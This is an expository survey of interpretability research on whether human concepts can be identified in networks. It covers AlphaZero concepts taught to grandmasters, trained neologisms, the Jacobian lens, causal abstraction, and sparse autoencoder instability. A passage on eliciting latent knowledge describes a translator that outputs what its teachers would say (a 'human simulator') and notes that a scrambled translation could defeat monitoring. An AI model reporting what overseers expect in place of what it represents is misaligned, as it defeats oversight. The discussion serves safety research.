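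The score measures novelty only in what people play, as AlphaZero's network represents it. If grandmasters understood an idea but avoided it because it is too risky against a human opponent, the filter would still count it as new. Schut and colleagues accept that judging novelty is partly subjective, since a new idea may be closely related to familiar ones such as sacrificing a piece. They argue that such an idea can still be new if it applies familiar principles to positions where players wouldn't normally think of them.

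### Testing four grandmasters

The four participants were all current or former world champions. Each studied three or four concepts, and no two studied the same ones. They first tried to solve four puzzles for each concept, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations. Finally, they tried four new puzzles for each concept. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and last stages at random and never told the players which puzzles shared a concept.

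| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study | Reported gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 16 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 6 |

The last row is slightly inconsistent. The gain of 6 points and the 44 percent reported in the preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) both fit a final score of 7 out of 16. With that correction, the four players together went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25 percent) to 24 (46 percent).

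All four improved, but the evidence is weaker than the reported statistics would imply. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and the article gives a standard error of 0.12, which would make this a very clear result. But each change is a whole number of puzzles, and whole-number changes with this pattern and average must have a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain might still be statistically significant, but by much less. As a rougher check, if each of the ten scores that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, eight or more would have risen about 5 percent of the time.

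A more serious problem is that Schut and colleagues describe no control group of players who practised on unrelated positions, although they made this comparison for the student network. Without it, the grandmasters may have learned only that these puzzles have strange answers. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that players at this level already look for moves that aren't obvious. That probably reduces the effect, but the first player's scores suggest it could still matter, because someone who solves none of 12 puzzles and then sees 12 surprising solutions has a good reason to look for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would require a larger one.

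The puzzles also count a move as correct if AlphaZero chose it, but some of AlphaZero's choices are fairly arbitrary. McGrath and colleagues trained it four times and compared the networks on a well-known opening position where many experts consider two replies equally good. Two of the networks gave one reply a probability of about 90 percent, and the other two gave it less than 10 percent. A player who learned to guess these choices would score better on the puzzles without understanding chess any better. Schut and colleagues limited this risk by ignoring pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally.

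### What the players could say

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square, as most strong players would. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward. This tempted Black to attack it with a pawn, and the bishop then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The only difference was that the black pawn had advanced one square, which left Black's king less well protected. A few moves later, White gave up its queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop, worth six together. White has the better position after this trade, but would be losing if the pawn were still on its old square.

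The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before studying it and two of four afterwards. The player could explain individual moves well. In another of the puzzles, they said AlphaZero's queen move was useful because it prevented a knight move, protected a pawn and prepared a later advance, but they called the advance "not natural". Other comments from the group included "something new" and "very complicated".

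These comments are about particular moves, not about what a set of puzzles has in common. The researchers themselves describe the concept as using short-term tactics against an opponent's weaknesses for long-term or defensive purposes, often by improving where the player's pieces stand. They admit that this description may be incomplete and that the common element may not be obvious. Many chess plans would fit it, so a student would learn very little from the description alone.

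The researchers estimated how the new concept related to known ones, and found it was connected with gaining space and recapturing pieces. These connections help place the concept among familiar ideas, but they don't define it.

The study is nevertheless a strong counterexample to the broadest version of the streetlight objection, because the method found these concepts without anyone choosing, labelling or describing them first. The players were also in a better position than the explorer in Benson-Tilsen's koan, because they had spent their lives practising the activity where the alien idea was useful.

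### New words for a language model's concepts

Schut and colleagues used puzzles partly to avoid describing the concepts. They point out that any description has to use existing words, which will make a new concept resemble old ones. Been Kim, who worked on both AlphaZero studies, took up this problem for language models. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people need new words for machines' concepts.

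*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) develops a way to train such words. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. Researchers add a made-up word with its own embedding and collect examples of the kind of answer the word should produce. They then adjust the embedding, without changing the rest of the model, until the model gives that kind of answer when a prompt asks for it using the new word.

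One of these words made the model give incorrect answers. The researchers initialised the word's embedding with that of "single", which has no obvious connection with being wrong. They then gave the model a questionnaire about the word that asked it, for example, to plan an answer of that kind. In one version they also wrote the beginning of the model's reply, so that it only had to complete a sentence about what such answers are like. Gemini, a Google model, summarised the completed questionnaire and correctly identified the behaviour. Some questions produced nothing useful for some words.

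This result is promising because the training changed only an embedding and the model could then describe the effect in English. New words also worked better than examples in the prompt when the researchers wanted answers with several properties at once, such as being both short and numerical. But people had chosen these properties, so the experiments show that a model can describe a familiar concept under an unfamiliar name. To study an unfamiliar concept, researchers could take a sparse autoencoder feature that nobody has managed to name, train a new word on texts that strongly activate the feature, and ask the model what the word means.

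The answer might be hard to interpret because of what the paper calls machine-only synonyms, which are words that seem unrelated to people but have similar effects on the model. As an invented example, suppose that a new word makes a model answer in a single sentence, and the model suggests "copper" as a synonym. A researcher might dismiss the suggestion as nonsense. But if requests for a "copper answer" also produce single sentences, the suggestion was accurate, because the model associates "copper" with brevity even though English speakers don't.

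Such words are a small case of ontology mismatch, and they are easy to notice when they look absurd. A description that sounds sensible could have the same problem. Suppose the model describes its new word as "calm, direct answers", and putting this phrase in a prompt has the same effect as the word. The phrase might work because of its ordinary meaning, or because the model associates "calm" with something that people don't. To find out which, researchers could ask people to reword the description and then test several versions. If every version works, the meaning is probably one that people share. If only the original wording works, the phrase is useful in prompts but doesn't explain what the new word means.

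### What a model is ready to put into words

Asking a model about a concept can work only if the model can talk about it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied which of its representations a model can express. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that only a small part of the brain's activity becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) contrasts this activity with automatic processing, such as adjusting posture or turning marks on a screen into words.

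Their tool is the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table that shows how much each output of a system would change after a small change in each input. According to *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (Bownds, 2026), the lens measures an activation's effect on what the model eventually outputs, averaged over many contexts. Suppose strengthening a pattern of activations raises the model's score for the word "diamond" by 0.2 in one context, 0.4 in another and 0.3 in a third. The average is 0.3, so the pattern tends to make the model more likely to say "diamond". The model may be ready to say the word even if it never does in the current conversation.

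The researchers call the set of representations they found this way the J-space. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), an outside commentary by two neuroscientists, locates it in a band of the model's intermediate layers. Whether this amounts to consciousness is a separate question. The division between what a model can and can't report is useful for ontology identification because a questionnaire or a new word is likely to work only on what the model can report.

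The lens is limited for this purpose because it identifies representations through their effect on words. A concept that no existing word fits might show up as a mixture of several words, or not at all. A representation outside the J-space isn't necessarily alien to people, either. For example, a model could use a detector for plural nouns automatically and be unable to report it, although linguists have had a name for plurals for centuries. The lens could help researchers decide where to investigate, but the concepts it misses would need a method more like the chess puzzles.

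### What would show that a concept was transferred

The grandmasters' higher scores could have come from learning AlphaZero's concepts, but they could also have come from practice, a greater willingness to play strange moves, or easier puzzles in the last stage. More importantly for ontology identification, a player might have learned a useful concept that differs from AlphaZero's but leads to the same moves in most of the puzzles. The examples would then have improved the player's score without teaching the player AlphaZero's concept.

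Researchers could control for the effects of practice by teaching two groups different concepts. One group would study concept A and the other concept B, and everyone would take tests on both before and after. If scores rose from 25 to 46 percent on the concept players studied, and from 25 to 40 percent on the one they didn't, only 6 of the 21 points would be specific to the concept. The study would have to be larger. Even if scores on the unstudied concept didn't improve, the researchers would need nearly 80 puzzles for each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. World champions have little time for this, but strong players below that level might also learn some of the concepts.

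The test should also include positions where the concept doesn't apply. The queen sacrifice is good when Black's pawn has advanced but terrible when it hasn't. Players who have learned the concept should sacrifice the queen only when the pawn has advanced, while players who have merely become more adventurous would sacrifice it either way. The existing puzzles can't distinguish these players because AlphaZero's surprising move is always the right answer.

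A finer test would use the concept vector itself. For each new position, researchers can calculate how much more strongly the concept is present on the chosen line than on the rejected one. They could then compare the ranking this gives with players' own rankings of how well the idea fits each position. Players could do this without naming the idea. If a player's concept were slightly different, their ranking would match the vector's on the clearest cases and differ elsewhere, which would show where the two concepts differ. The researchers would first have to check that AlphaZero uses the vector, for example by removing that direction from its activations and seeing whether it stops choosing these plans.

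Benson-Tilsen's standard of understanding suggests a harder test, in which a player who has studied the puzzles explains the idea to someone who hasn't. If the second player then improves on new puzzles but not on control puzzles, people can pass on the concept without the machine. Failure would be less informative, since experts often have skills they can't explain.

A player can also understand a concept without playing better. Someone could understand why AlphaZero gives up its queen but fail to calculate the next ten moves accurately enough to do so safely. Scores fell on two of the concepts, and the researchers mention overthinking as one factor that may have affected the results. Asking players to predict AlphaZero's plan, then letting a computer check the calculations, would separate understanding the idea from being able to carry it out.

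A prediction test would also work for a language model, where there may be no equivalent of a better move. After studying examples of an unnamed feature, people could try to predict which new texts activate it, and what the model will write when researchers amplify it. A control group would study examples of a different feature. The new texts should include some that look like the examples but don't activate the feature, because otherwise people could do well with a familiar concept that only roughly matches the model's.

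## How many translations fit the same network

People who predict a feature correctly on every test text may still have a different concept in mind from the model's. Similarly, when one mapping from a network to human concepts passes every check that researchers apply, other mappings may pass too. If they disagree about what the network represents, the checks haven't identified its ontology. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning the evidence fits several incompatible explanations.

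### Interpretations that make people's answers true

In logic, an interpretation pairs each name with an object and each predicate, such as "is in the vault", with the set of objects it applies to. "The diamond is in the vault" is true under an interpretation if the object paired with "the diamond" belongs to the set paired with "is in the vault". The pairings don't have to be the ones the speaker intended.

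Suppose a network has one internal pattern that tracks a diamond and another that tracks an egg. It currently represents the diamond as inside a vault and the egg as outside. A scrambled translation could swap the two names and change the predicate to compensate:

| | Intended translation | Scrambled translation |
|---|---|---|
| "diamond" | diamond pattern | egg pattern |
| "egg" | egg pattern | diamond pattern |
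| "is in the vault" applies to | diamond pattern | egg pattern |
| "The diamond is in the vault" | True | True |
| "The egg is in the vault" | False | False |

If the scrambled predicate always undoes the swap, the two translations agree on every sentence, so checking more sentences won't distinguish them. This is harmless for someone who only wants answers. But someone who used the swapped translation to find the network's "diamond" pattern, either to monitor it or to build it into a system's goal, would get the "egg" pattern instead.

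A more dangerous rival translation agrees with the intended one only on the sentences people can check. According to one argument about eliciting latent knowledge, training will tend to produce such rivals, because being true under some interpretation is a weak requirement. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard logic of names and predicates, has an interpretation that makes them all true. A translator could therefore work out what its teachers would say, then construct an interpretation of the network's activations that makes those answers true. It would technically be translating the network, but its answers would match those of a human simulator. The translator gets feedback only from its teachers, whereas speakers of either language can object to a mistake when people translate between two languages.

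A real network limits the choice of translations, and the number that fit the labels by chance depends heavily on how large that choice is. For a rough calculation, suppose a network has a million features that are each on or off at random, and people have labelled ten situations according to whether the diamond is in the vault. Each feature has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten labels, so nearly 1,000 features will match by chance. With 30 labels, the expected number falls to about 0.001. But if a translation can also depend on whether two features agree, there are about 500 billion pairs, and roughly 470 of them will match all 30 labels. Real features are also correlated with one another, so some alternative translations would still match after many more labels than this.

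W. V. O. Quine made a similar argument about human languages in *Word and Object* (1960). His linguist hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. She could translate this as "rabbit", but also as "undetached part of a rabbit", since one is never present without the other. Asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one wouldn't tell her which is right, because she could adjust her translation of "the same as" to compensate. Quine concluded that incompatible translation manuals could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, and that no further fact makes one of them correct. This is a stronger claim than underdetermination, under which one manual could still be correct even if the evidence can't show which. Interpretability researchers have more evidence than the linguist, since they can inspect and change a network's internals, but they still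 have to match internal patterns to words, and the scrambled translation does that too.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi take nearly the opposite view. They argue that a network contains a unique explanation of itself, consisting of the computations it performs on its learned representations. An interpretation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer, so producing the same outputs isn't enough. This standard is sensible and would rule out many translators that merely imitate their teachers, but the results depend heavily on what researchers decide to count as a match.

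### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a formal account of what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. The algorithm abstracts the network if some map connects the network's states to the algorithm's variables and changing a variable has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network.

Consider a task with four symbols, where the answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm for this uses two variables:

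- L is 1 if the first two symbols match, and 0 otherwise.
- R is 1 if the last two symbols match, and 0 otherwise.

The algorithm answers yes when L and R are equal. For AABC, L is 1 and R is 0, so the answer is no. For DEFF, L is 0 and R is 1, so the answer is again no. If we run the algorithm on AABC but take L from DEFF, both variables are 0 and the answer becomes yes.

An interchange intervention makes the same change in the network. Researchers run the network on DEFF, record the part of its activations that supposedly represents L, and insert that part while the network processes AABC. If the network now answers yes, the intervention has succeeded. The network can't have copied its answer to either input, because both answers were no. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interventions that produce the algorithm's answer.

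The part that represents L needn't be a single neuron. Suppose a layer has two neurons, with activations L + R and L − R. For AABC they are 1 and 1, and for DEFF they are 1 and −1. Copying the first neuron's activation from DEFF into AABC changes nothing, and copying the second changes both variables. Half the sum of the activations is L, and half their difference is R. With a map that uses these two quantities as coordinates, we can set L to 0, leave R at 0, and convert back to activations, which are then both 0.

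Distributed alignment search, a method from Atticus Geiger and colleagues, finds such maps by training them so that interchange interventions give the algorithm's answers. Geiger's group used linear maps that only rotate or reflect the activations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without the restriction to linear maps. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task. The theorem covers interventions whose values could arise from real inputs, and it rests on five assumptions:

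1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, even if the list is infinite, as it is for pieces of text.
2. Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input exactly.
3. In every layer, some setting of the activations would produce each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

Roughly, the second assumption lets the map recover the input from the activations and calculate the algorithm's variables itself. The third lets it set the activations to values that produce the algorithm's answer, whatever that answer is. Such a map resembles a lookup table, and Sutter and colleagues compare it to extreme overfitting. They consider the assumptions reasonable, although the third can fail in some language models. The theorem guarantees only that a map exists, not that training would find it or that it would work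 on new inputs.

The researchers therefore trained different kinds of maps, first on a small network that solved a version of the matching task almost perfectly. With linear maps, the accuracy of interventions for the two-variable algorithm fell sharply in the third layer, which would normally suggest that L and R are easier to find in earlier layers. With a flexible map, made from a reversible neural network, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so the apparent evidence about where L and R are disappeared.

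They then applied flexible maps to networks with random weights. These networks can't solve the task, so the theorem doesn't cover them, but the most complex maps still achieved over 80 percent accuracy. They also tested Pythia language models on completing sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm had one variable, which recorded the order of the names. Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task, but flexible maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size.

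An untrained model hasn't learned this algorithm, so the map must have supplied most of it. High intervention accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a network uses a concept. A sufficiently flexible map can learn the task by itself, which is also a known weakness of probes.

Alignment failed for one rival algorithm for the matching task, which stored the first symbol. Its accuracy stayed near 50 percent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps weren't powerful enough, since further tests suggested that the network still carried the information. The number of translations researchers find therefore depends on which maps they can train as well as which maps exist.

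Linear maps may miss concepts that a network stores non-linearly, while flexible maps can make a network appear to implement an algorithm that it doesn't. Suppose a linear map reaches 80 percent accuracy and a flexible one reaches 95 percent. The extra 15 points could come from a non-linear concept in the network or from the map's own computation. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity.

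### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Rival explanations can also arise without flexible maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to list possible explanations exhaustively or nearly so. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. A network might do this by checking that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Alternatively, it might check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first. These are different algorithms because their intermediate steps differ.

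The researchers first looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that can do the whole task without the rest, and found 85 that made no mistakes. For each circuit, they looked for ways to assign a logical operation, such as "and" or "or", to every neuron so that the operations fitted the activations. They found an average of 535.8 ways per circuit. In a second search, they started with two algorithms and looked for neurons that could stand for their intermediate steps. They found 159 mappings with perfect intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

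As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one mapping. Networks trained on several logical operations at once had fewer explanations, though the decline was no longer significant beyond four operations. This is mildly encouraging for larger models, which have to use the same neurons for many tasks.

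There are probably fewer different concepts than the totals suggest. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, but a network could really contain it twice, just as GPT-2 small contains backup heads. Two circuits could also differ only by a harmless connection. And "exclusive or" has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise the researchers added, so there is little evidence to distinguish one explanation from another. Redundancy can't fully explain the totals, though, because the second search found perfect mappings for two different algorithms.

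### Dictionaries that change with size and random seed

A sparse autoencoder is supposed to find a network's features without anyone proposing an algorithm first. If it found the network's own units, a larger dictionary should add missing features without changing the others, and two training runs should find the same features, but neither happens reliably.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small. They inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measured how well the combination reconstructed the network's activations. If the error fell, the new feature carried information the smaller dictionary had missed. If it rose, the feature duplicated information already there, and the researchers could swap it for its counterparts.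 They found both kinds, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete, and the larger ones also divided up some of the same information differently.

Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary could have six features, one for each colour and each shape, and would use two of them for a blue square. A larger one could have nine features, one for each combination, and would use only one. Both describe the activations perfectly. As in feature absorption, training favours the dictionary that uses fewer features at a time, even if the network handles colour and shape separately. Leask and colleagues found real features that seem to be such combinations, including one for Einstein that they could break down into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They recommend choosing a dictionary's size to suit the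 task, and are unsure whether a uniquely correct set of units exists.

The random seed, which sets an autoencoder's starting weights, also affects which features it learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other to maximize average similarity. They counted a match as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both for the directions that detect the feature and for those that reconstruct it. The autoencoders shared 42 percent of their features for Pythia-160M, with about 32,000 features per dictionary, and 30 percent for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000.

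Some of the unshared features were meaningful. One responded to definite articles and other common words in legal language, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.91 out of 1. When the researchers compared nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35 percent of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. Dictionaries trained with an older design were also more stable, and earlier studies of GPT-2 had found that more than 90 percent of features were shared. So part of the instability comes from the design of the autoencoder.

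These results may mean that the network has a definite set of features and each dictionary captures a different sample of them, or that the dictionaries divide the same information differently, as with the coloured shapes. Only in the second case would the dictionaries be rival translations. Researchers could use Leask's insertion test to distinguish the two cases, by adding unshared features from one seed's dictionary to another's. A lower error would suggest that the receiving dictionary had missed something, and a higher error that it had described the same thing differently.

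### Ways to narrow the choice

The most direct response is to restrict the maps, for example to linear ones. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own ability, as one would expect if the maps were detecting something the model had learned. But they sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may have supplied part of the solution too. Restricting the maps also assumes something about how networks store concepts, which is one of the questions researchers want to investigate. A partial remedy is to train the same kind of map on an untrained copy of the network. If guessing would score 50 percent, and a map scores 85 percent on the trained network but only 50 percent on the copy, its success depends on something the network learned. Scores of 95 and 90 percent would be much weaker evidence of this.

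Researchers can also require a map to work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues tried this on the Pythia task by using different names for training and testing, and the flexible map's accuracy was low. This test is good for ruling out maps that memorise. It is less useful for separating two translations that also agree on all the new inputs, as "diamond" and "expensive" would if diamonds were the only expensive objects in the texts. To separate those, researchers need texts about cheap diamonds or other expensive objects, and they won't know to look for them unless they already suspect the confusion.

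A natural way to choose among the remaining candidates is to prefer the simplest. This counts against the scrambled translation, which has to swap the diamond and the egg and then swap them back. But Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity couldn't single out one explanation for their networks, and they ask whether an extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different account. The simplest translation might also be wrong, since a preference for short translations can favour the human simulator when a system's concepts are very different from ours.

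The fourth response is to accept that several explanations remain and say exactly which ones. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) proposes that researchers state the quantity they want to know, the changes they can make to the network, and the "equivalence class", which is the set of explanations they can't tell apart using those changes. Its analogy is two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet. Likewise, a new kind of experiment can let researchers distinguish explanations that they couldn't tell apart with earlier ones.

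How small the class needs to be depends on the purpose. Suppose one analysis describes a network with two features, colour c and shape s, and another uses u = c + s and v = c − s. Both carry the same information, and researchers can use either to detect colour, since c = (u + v)/2. But setting u to zero to delete colour also changes the shape. If c and s are both 1, then u is 2 and v is 0, and setting u to zero makes c and s both zero. Researchers can therefore tolerate any reversible linear mixing of the features when they classify inputs, but they need to separate the features to edit a single piece of knowledge. Joshi and colleagues think that steering a model's behaviour often falls in between, because it may be enough to find the group of dimensions that a concept occupies.

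Published claims often don't make these distinctions. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. In a typical case, researchers show that changing a component affects a behaviour, then claim to have found "the" circuit responsible, as if no other could produce the same behaviour.

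### Whether non-uniqueness defeats the experiments

Underdetermination doesn't defeat empirical study, because many translations fail at least one test. The flexible maps failed on new names, and comparison with an untrained network reveals maps that do the computation themselves. Closer study also reconciled the two rival accounts of how networks multiply permutations. These results show that experiments can reduce the number of translations, just as evidence rules out hypotheses in other sciences, though they don't show that exactly one will remain.

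Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world using different quantities and make the same predictions. If all the surviving translations of a network agree about whether the diamond is in the vault, in every situation that could arise, someone who wants that answer doesn't need to choose among them. The ambiguity is a problem when translations agree in the situations researchers have tested but disagree in later ones.

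Non-uniqueness weakens the standard positive result in ontology identification. A mapping that passes every check shows that the network can be described as having a concept of diamond, under the kind of map the researchers allowed. To conclude that the network has that concept rather than a similar one, they also need evidence against the alternatives. Researchers who want to show that a network lacks a concept should use flexible maps, because a linear map can miss a concept represented in a non-linear form. Even then, a failure may only mean that the map was too weak, as Sutter and colleagues suspected when they couldn't find the first symbol.

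Researchers could also train many different maps that pass the same checks, then search for situations where the maps give different answers about the diamond. In a simulated world, its builders could look up the correct answer and discard the maps that got it wrong. With a real system, people may be unable to find out which map is right, but they would still know from the disagreement not to rely on the answer. Agreement would be less informative, because maps trained on the same human labels may all have learned to predict what people would say.
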